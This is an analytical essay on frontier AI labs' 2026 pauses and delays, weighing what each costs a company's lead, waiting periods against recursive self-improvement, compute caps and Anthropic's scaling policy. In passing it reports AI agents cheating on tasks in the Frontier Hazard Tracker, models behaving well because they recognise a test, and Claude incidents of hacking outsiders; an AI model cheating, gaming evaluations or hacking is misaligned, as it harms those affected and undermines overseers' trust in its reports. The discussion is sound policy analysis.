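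The pause probably didn't cause OpenAI's sales to stop growing, even though growth stopped at almost exactly the moment the pause ended. Customers could use every product throughout the pause, and Anthropic released the top-ranked Opus 5.5 two days after the incident. At most, the pause delayed GPT-6.2 by 11 days, and releasing it that much sooner would hardly have restarted growth.

Google gained the most ground that autumn, beginning with the release of Gemini 4 Argon in September. But it must have started work on Argon well before OpenAI's pause, so the release isn't evidence that Google sped up in response.

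### November: Anthropic delays its next model

Amodei's November essay disclosed several measures at once, which Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, lists:

- Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then.
- It will not use a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days. It also limited the internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests.
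- It is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved in recent months.
- It held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) presents the hold on releases as current. Rojas' wording would also fit a hold that had ended before Fable 5.2 came out on November 9. Either way, Anthropic kept selling all its existing models and continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the pretraining delay.

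Amodei said that this pause, unlike the earlier ones, did not follow an incident. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be due to spend the next weeks on later stages anyway. Anthropic did have a new unreleased model that month, with the lowest loss the company had ever reported, so it had something to work on. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a sham pause. Outsiders can't tell how much of the six weeks Anthropic would have spent on later stages anyway, and it lost nothing by pausing pretraining for that time.

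Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Parekh notes that a week earlier they had fallen below the offer price of $83. One day's movement in a newly listed, volatile stock is weak evidence, but there was no immediate drop to blame on Anthropic's caution.

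Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by calling for shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). They did not offer to match the six-week delay. Anthropic will probably not release the postponed model until well into 2027, so the delay could not have affected any ranking score by early December.

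### Short, overlapping and without a comparison group

Most of these pauses would have had effects too small to detect on any capability index. In the autumn of 2026, the leading companies gained about one to four ECI points a month. If each day of pause delayed progress by a full day (a pass-through of 1), an 11-day halt would set a company back 0.4 to 1.5 points, less than the two-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1.

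The pauses also overlapped. Anthropic restricted its reinforcement learning for several weeks after late July, and OpenAI paused some of its own in the second half of August. If each lost two weeks, the gap between them stayed the same, and comparing their scores would not show the delay.

Google DeepMind can't serve as a control for the effect of a pause, because it had several advantages at once. By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading labs that had disclosed a pause, and Google climbed the rankings that month. But Google attributed its rise to extra compute, among other things.

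Still, the cases count against the idea that a leading company loses its position within weeks of any pause. OpenAI and Anthropic each took first place on a major index within days of disclosing or completing a pause. The evidence about rivals is more ambiguous, because they tended to announce restraint of their own, but a company that decided to hurry would have no reason to announce it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing rather than ad hoc decisions. If companies announced pauses in advance and let outsiders verify them, it would also be possible to measure what a developer loses by pausing.

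### Is six weeks "very substantial"?

Amodei calls the pretraining delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With a pass-through of 1, a six-week delay would use up 46% of a three-month lead over another American company, 23% of a six-month lead over Chinese models, or 12% of a 12-month lead over them. With the assumed pass-through of 0.6, those shares fall to 28%, 14% and 7%.

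The leads may be shorter than Amodei's wording suggests. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic is unlikely to have even a month's lead to use for safety research when it most needs one. On the public ECI, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 about a week after Fable came out. Six weeks is longer than either of these leads, so losing six weeks could easily drop Anthropic to second place.

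Lifland reaches a very different answer. In his organisation's model of AI progress, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a pass-through of 0.05 to 0.07. He thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. The effect is small because Anthropic loses a few weeks of access to one larger model but continues research that improves its methods.

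These estimates measure different things. The delay may well shorten Anthropic's lead in the next generation of models by three or four weeks, which would matter to a company worried about OpenAI, but it does very little to postpone the arrival of dangerous AI. Amodei's description fairly represents what Anthropic is risking commercially and technically, but it misleads anyone who thinks it means the world gets six extra weeks to prepare.

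Anthropic loses less ground to OpenAI because OpenAI paused too. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post observed that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount that autumn. OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, compared with Anthropic's 42. If every pause had a pass-through of 0.6, Anthropic would lose about ten days to OpenAI, rather than the 25 it would have lost if OpenAI had not paused. The calculation leaves out Anthropic's summer restrictions and OpenAI's abandoned training run, which could move the result in either direction.

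### Fourteen days or sixty to ninety

Amodei wants a law that would ban using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days, and let an agency extend the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which would happen without human intervention or understanding. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long.

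Such a wait recurs with each new model, so even short waits add up. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that there are six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. If all progress halted during each 14-day wait, the total delay would be 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate.

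In practice research would continue with slightly older models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect using a model from the AI Futures Project, the group for which Lifland writes. Lifland's own estimates concern two earlier milestones:

| Wait for each new model | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
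|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 days | 126 days | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |

The 14-day rule delays superintelligence by 2.6 times the length of a single wait, and the 60-day rule by 2.1 times. Both ratios are above 1 because the wait is repeated for each new model. If six models have to wait, as in Häggström's example, the 60-day waits add up to 360 days, and each day of waiting delays superintelligence by only 0.35 days on average. Under the 14-day rule, the average is 0.44 days.

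Gould and Bostock's results agree well with Lifland's, but both rely on the same group's modelling, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Changing one assumption can move the whole timeline. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures model so that AI improves slowly at judging whether a promising result has real value, a skill that is hard to train because it is hard to score. AI that can outperform top experts then arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. If progress compounds more slowly, keeping the newest model out of research probably causes less extra delay too.

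The effect of a wait also depends on when it starts and what it forbids. Anthropic's 14 days start after training and rule out only capabilities research, so the new model can be used for safety work or in products immediately. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter wait. A developer would send an auditor a fingerprint of a model's exact weights and could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, initially ten and perhaps eventually 90. The developer could keep training the model during the wait. annawang decided against pausing training too, because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would accumulate unused and make the next jump in capabilities larger.

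Limiting research compute would slow progress more than a 60-day wait would. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by a year. That is about three times the delay to superintelligence from a 60-day wait. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps about as good as waits or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap works immediately and a wait has more effect in the long run.

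### Slowing alone or together

When two companies slow down, the change in A's lead over R depends on the difference between their delays:

change in A's lead = q_R × d_R − q_A × d_A

- *q_A* and *d_A* are A's pass-through and delay.
- *q_R* and *d_R* are those of its rival.

If both adopt a 60-day wait and get similar help from their agents, the two terms roughly cancel. If A does it alone, the modelled delay of 126 days is longer than the two- or three-month lead a front-runner might have. The 14-day wait would delay A by 37 days, or between 40% and 60% of such a lead. This is probably why Amodei wants a law for the longer wait and offers to adopt only the shorter one unilaterally. Häggström rejects that reasoning on moral grounds, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

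A company can limit its loss by making its pause conditional. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading lab stop capabilities research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if no other lab follows. If a lab gave the others 30 days to join and none did, it would lose about 30 days of lead at a pass-through of 1, though the product work might win it some customers. Irving thinks it may be no easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions, which companies rarely do.

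Irving was responding to the blogger Scott Alexander. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues against stopping unconditionally with no plan for what happens if the race goes on. If a global pause proves impossible, he proposes that the companies that take alignment seriously pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next developer lasts. Two companies that are a week apart but both two months ahead of a third could stop together for nearly two months before the third caught up. If the leader stopped alone, the second would catch up in a week.

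In June, Anthropic acknowledged that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange, but expected it to change which company leads without prompting wider deliberation, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Since then, several partial pauses by single companies have coincided with much deliberation and no clear change of leader. None was the full stop Anthropic had in mind, so its prediction remains untested.

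A slowdown shared by American companies preserves their ranking among themselves but not necessarily their lead over China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and worse methods to steal. Amodei's upper range for the American lead is 6 to 12 months, and a shared 60-day wait would set American companies back about four months. If China kept its pace, the lead would shrink to between two and eight months. If China slowed by half as much as the United States, the lead would be between four and ten months.

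## Which lead the argument about less careful rivals needs

People who want a careful developer to stay ahead give four main reasons. Only one clearly requires the developer to be in first place, and it concerns a lead the public can't see.

| Reason for staying ahead | Lead it needs | Is first place necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Other companies copy its practices | Deployment, or enough standing with recruits and customers for rivals to notice | No, though it helps |
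| Safety research needs the strongest models | Unreleased models | No: access to a model near the best is enough for most work |
| Governments listen to leaders | Deployment and revenue | No: being one of the half-dozen main developers is enough |
| The first self-improving AI will shape what follows | Agents that do research inside the company, and compute to run them | Yes, and by a useful margin |

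### What each reason requires

Amodei calls the first reason the "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he describes something like competition for staff. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He denies that the term means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

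For this to work, a company must be attractive enough that rivals mind losing people to it, but it doesn't need the best model. Amodei thinks the strategy works better for the leading company, but he adds in a footnote that, contrary to a common assumption, it still works to some extent for others, only not "quite as powerfully". He was more emphatic in an October post replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, where he wrote that these forces are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the post. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) paraphrases it as saying that the strategy works only at the frontier, which is a stronger claim than Amodei made. Several companies can be at the frontier at once.

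Anthropic's own history supports the footnote. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when most people considered OpenAI's GPT-4 the best public model. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, which became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But GovAI also worries that others will use Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment as an excuse to weaken their own. A more prominent leader's bad examples would presumably have more influence too.

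The research argument depends on access. Studying how a model behaves requires being able to use it, and studying its inner workings or changing its training requires its weights and plenty of compute. Researchers can get all of this at a company in second place, or at an outside institute that a developer lets in. The leader does get a head start, because if some form of deception appears only in the strongest models, a developer two months behind will begin studying it two months later. But that head start comes from having the model, and selling the model to the public doesn't lengthen it.

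Calvin's list of complaints includes a comment he attributes to Anthropic, "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled this better. Taken literally, the comment means that only the leading company can do useful safety work, which is hard to reconcile with his footnote.

To influence governments, a developer seems to need size more than rank. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in California's SB 53 in 2025 and argued for a stronger version, when OpenAI was much larger. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House accord on AI. They included Meta and SpaceX, neither of which ranked first on a major index that autumn.

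A different argument is that if AI systems begin to design their own successors, the first company to reach that point might pull away from everyone else. In a 2023 fundraising document obtained by TechCrunch, Anthropic similarly predicted that nobody would be able to catch the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026. This has not come true so far, since Google climbed from seventh place among developers to the top three within a month.

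Arriving first may not be worth much by itself. If both companies' agents help them equally, a two-week lead stays at two weeks, however fast the companies are moving. To shape what follows, the leader needs enough time to use its lead, for example to find out whether its models are safe before a rival builds equally strong ones. The argument about less careful rivals therefore depends on a lead of some months in research agents and the compute they use.

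### One word for two leads

Critics can therefore object that the argument for staying ahead uses "lead" in two senses. Its defenders can point to evidence that a delay would make the developer lose its lead on public tests or in sales, then explain why losing the lead in self-improving AI would be terrible. Both claims may be true even if the delay would not put the lead in self-improving AI at risk.

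Suppose that Anthropic finishes a model and holds it back for two months. To get from there to a rival building self-improving AI first, all of the following has to happen:

1. OpenAI takes first place on the public tests.
2. Customers notice, and Anthropic's sales stop growing for two months. At the pace of last summer, this leaves it about $800 million a month short of where it would have been.
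3. Anthropic cuts its spending on compute by the full $800 million, out of roughly $3.3 billion a month. That is a cut of 24%.
4. Its research slows. In Greenblatt's formula, 24% less research compute with the same labour makes software progress 12% slower, which costs 1.4 months over a year.
5. OpenAI's research agents were less than 1.4 months behind, so OpenAI overtakes Anthropic.
6. The order in which the companies arrive matters, and OpenAI uses its position less carefully than Anthropic would have.

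The short form of the argument leaves out the steps between the first and the last. The third step is the weakest for a company with Anthropic's large reserves and long compute contracts.

The fourth step could be worse than the formula implies, because agents now do part of the research labour and run on the same chips as the experiments. If the cut reduced labour and experiments equally, progress would be 24% slower and Anthropic would lose almost three months in a year. A developer that relied heavily on its agents and had no reserves would therefore have good reason to fear a long delay.

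Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Whether it did depends on whether the lead is counted from February or June. Also in October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, according to Constantin. That was eight months after Anthropic had such a model but only four months after its customers did. The delay therefore took four months off Anthropic's lead in what people could buy, but did not directly reduce its lead in what its own researchers could use.

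Amodei's wording has shifted too. The October post said that Anthropic sacrificed a "model lead" by delaying Mythos, but when he linked to that post in November, he wrote of giving up chunks of a "commercial lead". A news report, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), describes November's six-week postponement of pretraining as a delay to a model's release, which would put a different lead at risk than a delay to pretraining.

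### Do the leads feed each other?

Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that a company can't lose one lead without weakening the others. The company with the best public model wins customers, their spending pays for chips, the chips speed up research, and the research produces the next model. If so, defenders can speak of "the lead" without equivocating, because each lead helps sustain the others.

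The loop exists. How much a delay at one point damages the rest depends on how strong each link is and how quickly it works:

| Link | Speed | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| First place on tests brings sales | Weeks | Moderate: some buyers switch, but most keep their existing supplier |
| Sales pay for compute | Months to years | Weak for a company with large reserves, strong for one without |
| Compute speeds up research | Months | Moderate: 10% less compute slows software progress by about 5% |
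| Faster research produces stronger unreleased models | Months | Strong |
| Stronger unreleased models win first place on tests | At the next release | Strong |

A research lead helps a company lead the market much more than a market lead helps its research. A company that keeps its internal lead can regain first place on the tests as soon as it releases a model. If it keeps first place by selling everything it has while its research falls behind, it will lose both leads within a generation or two. The argument about less careful rivals is therefore a strong objection to slowing research or compute purchases, but a weak one to delaying a release by a month or two.

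Some critics hold that a slightly weaker model would still sell, which would make even the first link unimportant. Anthropic's second quarter supports this view, because revenue grew 144% even though its strongest models were on general sale for less than two weeks of the quarter. OpenAI's autumn is evidence against it, because its sales stopped growing while its best models were roughly level with Anthropic's on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Demand was growing much faster in the spring than in the autumn, which may explain the difference. When a market doubles every quarter, a company in second place can still find plenty of customers. In a slower market, the same delay would lose it more sales.

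A developer that slows down and loses its lead may also find it harder to recruit, because good researchers may prefer to work for whoever is ahead. But if Amodei is right that many people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, delaying for safety might attract some of the staff a developer needs.

### A duty to delay that depends on a lead

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has a commitment headed "Anthropic in the lead". It applies if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and sees "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this", but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant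 lead".

GovAI summarises "highly capable" as able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic may be close to that bar. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company said in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met its threshold for automated research, which it intends to reflect the same definition. Anthropic based that judgement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. The day before, it had written that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

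That leaves the lead. Anthropic names no measure, no number of months and no outside judge. It acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies, and will have to use its best judgement. The answer in late 2026 depends on what it chooses to look at:

| If "lead" means | Anthropic's position in late 2026 | Does Anthropic have to delay? |
|---|---|---|
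| Public scores on the Epoch index | Roughly level with OpenAI | No |
| The strongest unreleased model | Unknown, because OpenAI has published no index score for its own | No, because ignorance is not "clear evidence" |
| Research agents | Reports a large speed-up, but no common test compares it with rivals | Arguable |
| Revenue | Clearly ahead of OpenAI | Not on this basis alone, because sales don't show what a rival can build |
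| Compute | Behind OpenAI at the end of 2025, and catching up | No |

As worded, the duty is harder to start than to end. It starts only if there is clear evidence about every competitor, but it ends if Anthropic merely stops believing that its lead is significant. Secrecy at other companies also makes the duty less likely to start, because the less Anthropic knows about OpenAI's best model, the harder it is to be sure that OpenAI won't soon have a highly capable one.

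Even when the duty applies, the delay uses up the lead on which it depends:

longest delay = (L − S) / q

- *L* is the lead at the start.
- *S* is the smallest lead that Anthropic would still call significant.
- *q* is the share of the delay that comes out of the lead.

With a three-month lead, a one-month minimum and a *q* of 1, Anthropic would have to delay for at most two months. With a *q* of 0.6, the maximum would be a little over three months. If Anthropic considered any lead under three months insignificant, it would never have to delay.

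A second commitment covers the case in which rivals are close. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. This commitment doesn't apply if even one of those competitors is careless. Neither commitment therefore requires Anthropic to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation that the argument about less careful rivals describes. Since April, however, the policy has stated that Anthropic may consider pausing in other circumstances. The pretraining delay in November fits that discretion better than it fits the lead clause, since OpenAI was so close.

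A third commitment doesn't depend on who is in the lead. If any competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything. In this race to the top, even a company in fifth place could raise Anthropic's standards.

The older policy was also less absolute than many people believed. According to GovAI, even the first version had an escape clause, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version extended the clause to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, disagree about whether earlier writing on such policies promised a unilateral pause. Some point to the discussion of escape clauses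 and to a plan that relied more on government action than on voluntary restraint. Others quote a statement that companies would delay development "if needed", which made no exception for what rivals were doing.

GovAI also notes that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because that could trigger a pause. The new policy gives it a reason not to believe it has a significant lead. Investors want to hear that it does have one. Anthropic could honestly tell them that it leads in revenue while concluding internally that its technical lead is too small to trigger anything in the policy.

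### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

The dispute over what Anthropic promised is older than its scaling policy. Some early supporters believed the company had promised not to advance the frontier, and felt misled when Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 on many tests in March 2024.

They had some grounds for this. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic said it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held this model back for roughly six months because it was unsure whether the model was safe. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled in a 2024 LessWrong comment that he had discussed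 the company's plans with Amodei in October 2022. He had come away thinking that Anthropic would train frontier models for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for others to raise the standard. The investor Dustin Moskovitz had described a similar impression.

However, none of Anthropic's well-known public documents contains such a promise, and nobody has produced a written commitment. *Core Views* argued that safety research needs frontier models, and in the spring of 2023 the company was telling investors that it intended to build a model far stronger than any then available. Impressions from a conversation are weak evidence of exact terms.

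Amodei probably gave several people the impression that Anthropic would avoid releasing the best model, without binding the company to it. Branwen remembered a more specific plan than "not pushing the frontier". It would have let Anthropic lead in unreleased models, where the research and self-improvement arguments apply, while giving up first place in public. By November 2026, Anthropic was selling the top-ranked public model and keeping a stronger one for itself, so if there was such a plan, the company has dropped the part that restrained releases.

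### Who would take Anthropic's place

The argument also assumes that whoever gains is less careful. Who is likely to gain depends on what Anthropic gives up. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs. The table compares that rate with those of models from the companies best placed to gain.

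| What Anthropic gives up | Who probably gains | How often the gainer's model cheated |
|---|---|---|
| First place on public tests | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Business customers | OpenAI, then Google | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0% |
| Chips rented from SpaceX | SpaceX's own AI lab, or Google | Grok 4.7: 50.9%; Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0% |
| Its lead in unreleased models | Probably OpenAI, possibly Google | Unknown |

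By this measure, the world would lose nothing if OpenAI took first place on the public tests, since its model cheated about a fifth as often as Anthropic's. The argument about less careful rivals looks much stronger for a lead in chips. If Anthropic returned its rented data centres to SpaceX, SpaceX might use them to train a successor to a model that cheated in half its runs.

However, cheating rates are a poor guide to how careful a developer is. Google made both Gemini 4 Neon, with a rate of 8.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the worst rate at 62.8%. A model can also behave well because it recognises a test, and a careful company might knowingly train a risky model to study it under secure conditions.

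A developer's care includes things that no test of a finished model can measure: how well the developer protects the model's weights, whether it monitors agents that work inside the company, and whether it would hold back a profitable model. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a mixed record on these, based on the incidents and pauses of 2026. Gemini 4 Neon seems to refuse fewer biology requests than the best models from either company, which suggests that Google's safeguards against misuse are looser in that area, regardless of how its agents behave on ordinary tasks.

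Many people would dispute that Anthropic is the careful developer. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners, have signed a statement about the severe risks of the company's work. Their own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement. Calvin objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were better explained by a misconfiguration than by misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked back that explanation.

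The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI or Google DeepMind is clearly less careful than Anthropic overall. That case is easier to make about SpaceX, or about a developer that publishes the weights of a model skilled at hacking. But those companies are not the closest rivals for most of the leads that a short slowdown puts at risk.

### Who benefits from the argument

Every leading developer can tell itself that its rivals are less careful. If they all believe this, each has a reason to keep going, and the result is the race they all say they regret. The argument is also convenient for whichever company is ahead, so some critics suspect plain self-interest.

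Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his worry, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also thinks Amodei's proposals for pacing all benefit Anthropic, for example by requiring the whole industry to adopt testing practices that Anthropic already has. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argues that Anthropic needs the industry to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought both companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

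Amodei answers with a list of nine decisions that he says cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. They include the delay of Mythos, safeguards so strict that competitors use them as a selling point against Claude, and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly and doesn't think any of them was a scheme, but he suspects that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice. He also draws a different conclusion from Amodei's footnote. If a company can run the race to the top from second place, Mowshowitz argues, then also racing for first place in capabilities isn't worth it, because it encourages everyone else to go faster towards a standard of safety that he considers far too low.

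A company's self-interest gives outsiders a reason to ask which lead it is defending, and to be suspicious if it is defending its sales, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. A developer that cared only about the four reasons would be fairly relaxed about losing first place on public tests for a month or two, and very reluctant to fall behind in research. Anthropic's conduct only partly fits that description. It kept Mythos from the general public for four months in the spring while its own staff used it. But in November it chose to postpone pretraining, which puts its research lead at more risk than a late release would.
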